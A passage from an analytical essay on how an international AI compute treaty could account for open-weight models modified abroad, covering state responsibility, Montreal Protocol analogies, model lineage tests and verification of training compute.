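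The article fits better if governments act on both sides. Suppose one state's public laboratory publishes a model and another state's defence ministry trains it past the cap. The releasing government would still need to have known about the ministry's plans. In earlier disputes over assistance, the assisting state's knowledge was seldom in doubt, because a government that opens its bases or airspace to another state's forces can hardly be unaware of the operation it is helping. Libya blamed Britain for the American bombing of Tripoli in 1986 because Britain had let the aircraft use its bases. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, mentions the states that opened their airspace or territory to the forces invading Iraq in 2003. But a government that publishes weights doesn't know who will train them or how far. According to the commentary,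 a state that gives aid doesn't normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) set a looser test, which a state meets if it should have known. If companies abroad had repeatedly trained one country's open models past the limit, its government could hardly claim to be surprised by the next case. But the principles also require both states' conduct to contribute to a single injury to someone else, and a training run above the limit may not injure anyone in particular.

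Intent is even harder to show. Moynihan considers it a difficult question how much knowledge or intent is required, but under the commentary, the government must have meant to facilitate the breach. A government that lets its companies publish models usually wants the models to be popular and doesn't care whether a foreign state exceeds its cap.

Contribution, by contrast, is easy to establish. The help must be significant but need not be essential. K2.5 supplied about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 and would supply 99.7 per cent for the language adaptation. Cursor could have started from GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2 instead. That doesn't affect this condition, but it could reduce what the releasing state owes, because a helper doesn't have to compensate for an act that would clearly have happened anyway.

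The last condition excludes any releasing state outside the treaty, since that state has no obligation to respect the cap. It would also exclude releases from before the treaty, including K2.5, because a state can't breach an obligation that wasn't yet in force for it.

The releasing state still answers only in the rare case where its government gives weights to another government, knowing and intending that the recipient will exceed the cap. It would then answer for its own help, not for the whole run. Even then, a third state might be unable to sue it, because the International Court of Justice doesn't rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to decide whether an absent state had acted lawfully. Here the absent state could be the one that modified the model.

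A treaty can set a stricter rule. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promise not to assist, encourage or induce other states to make nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues use similar wording for AI research. Article VIII of their draft forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by publishing it. They want each state to answer for its part when, for example, a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Article IV, which limits training, has no such clause, so the draft doesn't expressly forbid a state to let its companies publish weights. Negotiators who wanted the releasing state to answer for publication could extend the wording of Article VIII to models above a certain size. Then nobody would have to prove what the government knew about whoever later modified them.

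### Duties for the original developer

A treaty could also allow publication with conditions. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) discuss possible conditions in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They distinguish upstream developers, who make the base model, from downstream developers, who modify it. They would begin with voluntary guidance for both groups and binding duties for upstream developers only, because downstream developers are numerous and often small. They would regulate some downstream developers directly if that proved insufficient.

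They list seven kinds of upstream duty and concede that many would be impractical for open models. The table shows how each duty would apply to a model whose weights are public.

| Duty of the original developer | What it can achieve once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Test how modifications could increase the risks | Useful if the developer does it before release |
| Monitor modifications and cut off offenders | Little: the developer sees only what modifiers publish and can't withdraw their copies |
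| Limit the size of modifications, for example to 10 per cent of the original compute | Nothing technical; the limit can only be a licence term |
| Vet modifiers | Works only for those who need a contract with the developer |
| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Works for small modifications |
| Forbid certain modifications in the licence | Depends on finding the modifier and on a court that will enforce the licence |
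| Share information about the model | Works fully |

A limit of 10 per cent for K2.5 would be 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which Composer 2 would exceed thirtyfold. Moonshot could have imposed such a limit on Cursor, because Cursor obtained the model through a commercial partnership. Someone who downloads an anonymous copy has no such relationship with Moonshot and may never have seen the licence.

Safety margins also become impractical when modifications are large. To learn what K2.5 could do after three times as much additional training, Moonshot would have had to do that training itself. This is a strong objection to making the original developer answer for everything others do with a model. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have made the developer answer only for modifications below a fixed size.

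Williams and colleagues also warn that an upstream developer could avoid restrictions by having a subsidiary do the forbidden fine-tuning. They suggest that whoever has economic authority over the work should be held responsible, much like the control test for choosing a state. If the releasing company controlled the modifier, the company's home state would have to enter the added compute as well as the original.

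Their tentative scheme for regulating modifiers would need changing before a treaty could use it, because it is designed for small changes to very large models and misses large changes to medium-sized ones. A modifier would have duties only if the base model was already regulated, and if the modifier had knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk unacceptable, which could include heavy use of compute. With a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, K2.5 would be unregulated, so Cursor would have no duties even though it added 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

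The releasing state's remaining duties mostly concern what its developers can do before publication. It could require them to test a model's response to further training, record B and publish it with the weights, and it could refuse permission to publish if the tests went badly. After publication, it could still have a duty to warn. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines that another state had laid. The commentary stresses that this was Albania's own breach, not a share in someone else's. A compute treaty could similarly require the releasing state to warn the others if its developer discovered that a published model was more dangerous than it had seemed. The state could carry out this duty, unlike a duty to control the copies.

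### A base trained outside the treaty

None of these duties would bind a state that hadn't joined the treaty. Suppose the treaty caps each model at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company in a non-party state trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes it. A company in a party state then uses another 2 × 10²² FLOP to adapt it to the national language. The finished model has used about three times the compute the cap allows, but less than 0.1% of that compute was used in a party state.

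The modifying state could ignore B and enter only 2 × 10²² FLOP. Its ledger would then match the compute its chips performed, and nobody would need figures from a foreign developer that has no duty to report them. But the cap would no longer limit the models that people in treaty countries use and improve. Non-party states would become the suppliers of large base models, and companies inside the treaty would have a reason to pay for training there. The control test would cover a company that trained the base model through its own foreign subsidiary, but not one that waited for an independent developer to publish a base model.

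Charging B to the modifying state would put 3.002 × 10²⁵ FLOP in its account, so its company would exceed the cap with the first operation. The charge would not undo the original run or affect the state that allowed it. The rule would effectively ban modification, but unlike a simple ban, it would require inspectors to know B.

Banning companies from building on outside models that exceed the cap would be more honest. Inspectors would only have to establish that the base model was above the cap, not by how much. Companies would lose a reason to rely on outside models, and the states that trained those models would lose customers. However, the ban, like the whole-model rule, would rule out repairs to a faulty model. It would also be hard to enforce for small training runs. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, could do the whole adaptation in about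 two weeks.

### What MIRI's draft does about outsiders

Scher and colleagues focus on preventing such a base from being trained. Under Article VI of their draft, parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-party states, and could sell them other advanced chips only with authorisation. Companies from those states could still rent chips inside the treaty area under supervision, though Scher and colleagues suggest parties could end this too if necessary. The draft encourages, but does not oblige, parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party states.

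If these measures failed, Article XII would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware. It also applies to non-parties, but it refers to activities "in violation of" the draft's articles, which non-parties never accepted. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on the right of self-defence, which they think may require action before an attack. Whatever its legal basis, force would have to come before the model is published, because destroying the data centre afterwards would leave copies held elsewhere intact.

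The draft has no special rule for a foreign base that gets out anyway, so the usual limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would apply. In the example, the company could make its adaptation with approval and add at most a third of one per cent of B. The draft thus ignores B but sets a low ceiling on M. If a particular base made even that much post-training too dangerous, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower the limit at once for thirty days. Keeping it lower for longer would require approval from the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

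This is a better answer than charging B or banning the base, provided the ceiling applies to all runs combined. It allows repairs, keeps the ledger accurate and doesn't depend on a foreign developer's figures. It doesn't address use of the unmodified foreign model, which may matter more to the treaty's survival than any modification. Finke thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would probably count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which the law of treaties can accept as a ground for withdrawal.

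### Why the ozone formula fails for files

Negotiators have dealt with production in one country and use in another before. Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), each party has one limit on its production of the listed chemicals and another on its consumption, which the Protocol defines as follows:

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a state makes six tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and sells two tonnes each to states X and Y, each of the three states has a consumption of two tonnes. Subtracting exports makes sense for CFCs because the exporter no longer has the chemicals it sold, but a developer that publishes a model still has the model. The table applies the formula to a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and downloaded by one company in X and one in Y. It also shows two ways of changing the formula.

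| State | CFCs (tonnes) | Model, same formula (10²⁴ FLOP) | Model, exports not subtracted | Model, neither imports nor exports counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing state | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 12 = −6 | 6 | 6 |
| X | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

With the original formula, the total looks right, but the releasing state's account is negative even though it still has the model. If its allowance were 10²⁵ FLOP, publication would increase the room for further training from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, and each further download would add another 6 × 10²⁴. X could cancel its own entry by putting the file back online and waiting for one foreign download. A state could therefore train as much as it liked, as long as its models were downloaded abroad often enough.

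If the releasing state can't subtract exports, the figures for X and Y match those under the whole-model rule once their companies start to modify the model, before they add any compute. If the treaty counts neither imports nor exports, the figures match those under the added-compute rule. In both cases, the releasing state's entry stays at 6 × 10²⁴, however many people download the model.

An exception in the Protocol supports the same conclusion. Under the original text, a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties from 1993 (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). Public weights also reach non-parties, so a releasing state could hardly subtract them, even by the Protocol's logic. The 1987 definition of production doesn't mention recycling (FCDO, 1990), but the amended definition excludes recycled and reused chemicals. By the same reasoning, reusing a base model would not count as training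 it again.

A compute treaty could borrow another of the Protocol's rules more directly. A party may transfer part of its production allowance to another party if their combined production stays within their combined limits and both notify the secretariat. If a modifying state had too little allowance for a large run, the releasing state could transfer some of its own, and their combined allowance would stay the same.

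The trade rules are harder to copy for AI models. The original provisions, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year. That resembles a ban on foreign base models, but customs officers can stop a cylinder of gas at a port, whereas a model can arrive over any internet connection. The parties also planned to list products containing the chemicals and ban those from non-parties too. They later considered, in Decision V/17, whether they could restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them.

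A compute treaty would also have to distinguish models that contain a banned model from models trained on its outputs. A lightly fine-tuned model contains nearly all of its base model, so a ban on the base would naturally extend to it. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs but need not contain any of that model's parameters. If the treaty banned only models that contain a banned base, a company could train a new model on the base's outputs and lawfully publish it.

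## How can the base model and the added compute be checked?

A treaty that limits modified models depends on what inspectors can prove about them. Inspectors may have to establish which weights the modifier started from, how much compute had already gone into those weights (B), how much the modifier added (M), and whether the modifier declared every run. The evidence for M is much better than for B.

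### Matching a declared file

The base model is easiest to check when the modifier names it before training starts. An inspector can then compute the hash (a short string of characters derived from a file's contents) of the model file on the modifier's machines. If it matches the hash of the K2.5 file that Moonshot published, the run starts from K2.5.

The inspector has to check the hash before the first training step, because changing even one parameter produces a different hash. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) gives this as the reason hashes can't establish a finished model's ancestry. An inspector who arrives later needs a test that can identify the base model after training has changed its weights.

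### Comparing weights after training

A model trained from scratch starts as random numbers, and traces of those numbers survive training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses these traces to check whether two models share an origin. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose order is arbitrary. If one model derives from the other, each unit most resembles the unit in the same position in the other model, whereas in unrelated models the closest match could be anywhere in the layer. The test pairs up the most similar units and calculates how likely their positions would be to match so closely by chance.

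Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 7B. Their test identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities of a chance match too small to represent in a standard computer number format. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

A modifier could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test, which compares two parts of a layer that a modifier would have to shuffle in the same way. The second test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but unlike the first, it doesn't give an exact probability.

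*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six lineage tests on 56 models from seven families. The table shows how often each test correctly identified related and unrelated pairs. The last two columns give the similarity score between Llama 2 7B and versions of it trained on 13 billion and 700 billion more tokens. A score of at least 0.5 counts as related.

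| Test | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared | Score after 13 billion tokens | Score after 700 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, directly | 91.7% | 100% | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same texts | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CREF | Internal activity for chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
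| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| TrFP | How activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

PCS and ICS never classified unrelated models as related, but their scores fell sharply after heavy training. REEF's perfect scores in the last two columns mean little, because it also classified every unrelated pair as related. Models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity, regardless of who makes them. Even after Tang and colleagues corrected a statistical bias in REEF, a small Qwen3 model scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against its own fine-tuned version (0.674).

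TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method. It runs 200 short texts through a model and records how strongly each layer changes the text's internal representation, how that strength varies between neighbouring layers, and how far the representation has moved from its starting point. The resulting fingerprint for Kimi K2 takes up 0.14 megabytes, so a treaty body could easily keep one for every published model.

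The method resists deliberate evasion only while the 200 texts stay secret. When Tang and colleagues trained two models to look unlike their originals on one set of texts, the scores on those texts fell towards −1, but the scores on a secret set stayed above 0.5. A government accused under a treaty based on this test would want to repeat it, but couldn't without seeing the texts.

Neither study includes a modification as large as Cursor's. The most heavily modified model in Zhu and colleagues' sample is Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5 per cent of the original training budget. Composer 2's ratio of added to original training is about 3, eight times as high. TrFP's scores hardly changed over the range tested, which is encouraging, but accusing a state on the basis of such a large extrapolation would be risky.

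A reliable match can show that two models share ancestry, but it doesn't show which came first. Thakur and Khoury's own test, for example, gives the same score in both directions. In the earlier example of three modifiers in three states, Z's model would match the original base, X's version and Y's version. B is 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Z started from the original and 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it started from Y's version, so the inspector would also need download records or publication dates.

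Comparing weights can't identify a teacher model either. Thakur and Khoury treat a distilled model trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, and their test gave the same result in experiments on small models. Enforcing a treaty that counted the teacher's compute, as Aguirre does, would require the modifier's data records to prove that a teacher was used.

### When the weights are hidden

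Companies like Cursor let customers use a model but keep its weights private, so outsiders can only compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They then check whether the suspect model matches its supposed base more often than it matches unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the links they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, and they warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide a link. They didn't test the method on models whose modifiers were trying to avoid detection.

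Stronger evidence is available if the base developer helps. A language model retains more of the text it saw late in training than of the text it saw early. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to the base's training examples the later they came in the base's training. An unrelated model would show no such pattern, provided the developer had shuffled the data. In tests on over 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. But the test needs the order of the base's training data, which for K2.5 only Moonshot would have. A modifying state could object that the evidence came from its accuser's own company.

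Users discovered Composer 2's origin more simply, by spotting references to Kimi. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start, according to eWeek. A modifier facing a treaty violation rather than embarrassment would take more care to remove such references and might not confirm the model's origin.

### South Korea's ruling on origin

South Korea's science ministry has had to rule on where models came from. It runs a competition to develop national AI models, and entrants must train them from scratch. On 15 January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, one of five contestants. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that Naver's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B had used and fine-tuned some weights from the vision encoder of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

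According to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry's definition requires a developer to train the whole model from scratch with its own architecture, data and methods, but allows open-source tools. Critics argued that a developer who takes weights from another model, such as those of its vision encoder, also takes some of that model's intelligence, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Naver accepted the decision to cut Naver Cloud from the race.

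K2.5 would fail the same standard, because Moonshot started its image encoder from a Google model. That encoder would account for very little of the total in a compute ledger. A rule about origin and a rule about compute can therefore give opposite results for the same model, and a treaty would have to specify which one applies.

The ministry also had to deal with an accusation that turned out to be weak. On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the contestant Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he had found that some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters were 96.8 per cent similar. These parameters, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, are relatively few and can look alike in unrelated models.

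Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day and disclosed the model's entire training record. Digital Today reported that Ko apologised. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry still put the model through another round of verification before Upstage advanced to the next stage. Upstage had good reason to open its records because it wanted to stay in a government programme, but a company accused by a rival government would have much less to gain from doing so.

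### The original compute

Nobody can calculate B from a model's weights alone. The weight files show the number of parameters (N in the formula 6ND) but not the number of tokens the model trained on (D). The estimate of 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5 was possible only because Moonshot had published its token counts. Scher and colleagues note that confident compute estimates exist for only some models because public data is lacking.

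Suppose Moonshot had published only the weights. An inspector might guess that a model of this kind had trained on 15 to 45 trillion tokens, which puts B between 2.9 × 10²⁴ and 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a whole-model cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a modifier could add only 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the inspector used the high guess.

A treaty could set a default for such cases, as the EU does for modifiers that can't estimate B. The cautious default under the EU's ratio test is a small B, which makes the test stricter, but under a cap on the whole model it is a large B. If the treaty assumed a large B for undocumented models, modifiers abroad would face tighter limits because the developer hadn't disclosed the figure. A releasing state could then make its companies' models nearly useless to foreign competitors by keeping the figures secret.

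Most of this difficulty disappears for models trained under the treaty, because inspectors would have counted the base model's training when it happened. B would be the sum of those earlier entries. For models that predate the treaty, a developer could still open its logs, but the records an inspector would need to repeat parts of the training may not exist. At most about 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so negotiators could agree on a figure for each and list the figures in an annex.

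Neither solution works for a new model from a state outside the treaty. The training is over by the time anyone downloads the weights, and that state does not have to admit inspectors or make its developer answer questions. Other governments could estimate how many chips the developer had and how long it used them, but not how much of that compute went into this model.

### The added compute

M is easier to check because the modifier's chips are still running or have only recently stopped, and inspectors may be able to enter the building that houses them. The simplest evidence is chip-hours. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud companies already record these for billing, along with chip type, power use and network traffic.

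Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its maximum speed for 8-bit arithmetic, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour. At that rate, the compute added for Composer 2 would take about 5 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at 30 per cent of their maximum instead, the same number of chip-hours would correspond to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP rather than 1.8 × 10²⁵. An inspector can therefore calculate a firm upper limit on M from chip-hours alone, but needs performance logs to estimate it more closely. Billing records also cover only one provider at a time and omit companies that own their chips.

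Article IV of MIRI's draft would give inspectors far more information. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the state must report all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the agreement's technical body can ask for checkpoints, including the final model, and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

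The article doesn't require the report to include the starting weights, though the technical body can request further documents. Requiring a hash of the weights file would settle the question of origin before training began.

The duty to report all data in advance also fits reinforcement learning badly, because most of the training text doesn't exist when training starts. With Cursor's online method, some of it depends on what customers do later. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes beforehand, but a continuous stream of new data hardly qualifies. Inspectors would probably have to approve the tasks and the scoring system, and count the operations as they happened.

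An inspector can use training records to check a run after it has finished. During the run, the developer saves the weights at regular checkpoints, along with the data used between them. The inspector then picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and sees whether the result matches. Repeating the training also shows how many operations each interval takes. If the first checkpoint has the same hash as a published model, that shows the run started from that model.

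The inspector doesn't need to repeat everything. If a developer has falsified a tenth of 1,000 intervals, the chance that 30 randomly chosen ones include at least one false interval is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Repeating 30 intervals would take about 3 per cent of M. For a run at MIRI's post-training limit, that is 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For Composer 2 it would be 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times the limit. The two governments would also need somewhere to repeat the intervals, and Ansari describes a proposal for a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Records of this kind cover only the training that led to the final model, so abandoned experiments would have to be detected from the chip-hours.

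### Runs that nobody declared

These checks apply to runs that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the wider problem into monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking newly made chips, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first of the three to fail as the permitted amount of compute falls.

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one set of tests that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Sales records help, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the owners of roughly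 a million AI chips remain unknown.

This matters more for modifications than for new models, because a modifier has to hide only M. At MIRI's assumed speed, 100 H100s would reach the draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days, and 1,000 would take just over a day. Adding 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 chips about four months. A treaty with a low limit on M would therefore depend on finding clusters too small for anyone to find reliably, while one with a high limit would depend on finding larger ones.

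Lineage tests can help find unrecorded runs if the modifier publishes the modified model. If inspectors found that a new model derived from K2.5 and that no state had recorded any compute for it, they would know that a run was missing from the records. They would still have to work out who did the run and how many operations it took. If the modifier kept the model secret, inspectors would have nothing to compare.

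### What is ready now

Ansari grades 20 methods of monitoring chips and enforcing limits according to how close they are to use. The table shows those most relevant to a modified model.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Starting weights, M, undeclared runs | Ready | Takes many staff |
| Cloud billing records | M | Ready | One provider at a time |
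| Power monitoring | M, roughly; undeclared runs | Ready for coarse detection | Can't tell training from other heavy computing |
| Registry of chips | Undeclared runs | Near-term | Misses chips that nobody registered |
| Checkpoints with partial re-runs | Starting weights, M | Needs research | No protocol yet proven secure and efficient |
| Operation counters built into chips | M | Needs research | No working prototype secure enough |

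H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. For now, governments mostly rely on what developers report. Ansari found no independent technical check on compute figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

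Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about facilities that inspectors already know. They think permanent access, cameras, power and network measurements, and partial re-runs are enough, mainly because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the power cut. Cutting the power would stop a forbidden run, but it wouldn't show how many operations to enter in a ledger. They also leave open how the United States and China would each check the other's policing of its own companies.

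### What each counting rule needs

Under every rule, inspectors need some assurance that no run is missing. Beyond that, the added-compute rule requires the least checking, because it counts only M. If the treaty sets a lower limit for modifications than for new models, as MIRI's does, inspectors must also make sure that a supposedly new model doesn't start from existing weights, though they don't have to identify which weights were used.

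A threshold fixed in FLOP needs the same evidence, and even less for small runs, since a rough upper limit on M is enough to show that a modifier stayed below it. A threshold set as a share of B needs more evidence because inspectors must know the base, but a very rough figure for B will do for most modifications. The language adaptation of K2.5, at 2 × 10²² FLOP, stays below one third of B as long as B is more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate. B needs to be known precisely only when a modification is near the threshold. If the treaty also counts B against modifiers that cross the threshold, those few cases need a full account of the base.

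The whole-model rule requires the most information, because it needs that full account for every modification, however small: the exact version the modifier started from, all the compute earlier developers used on it, and M. Any error in B produces an equal error in the entry. If the figure for K2.5 were off by 30 per cent, the entry for the language adaptation would be off by 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ninety times the compute that the modifier's own chips performed.
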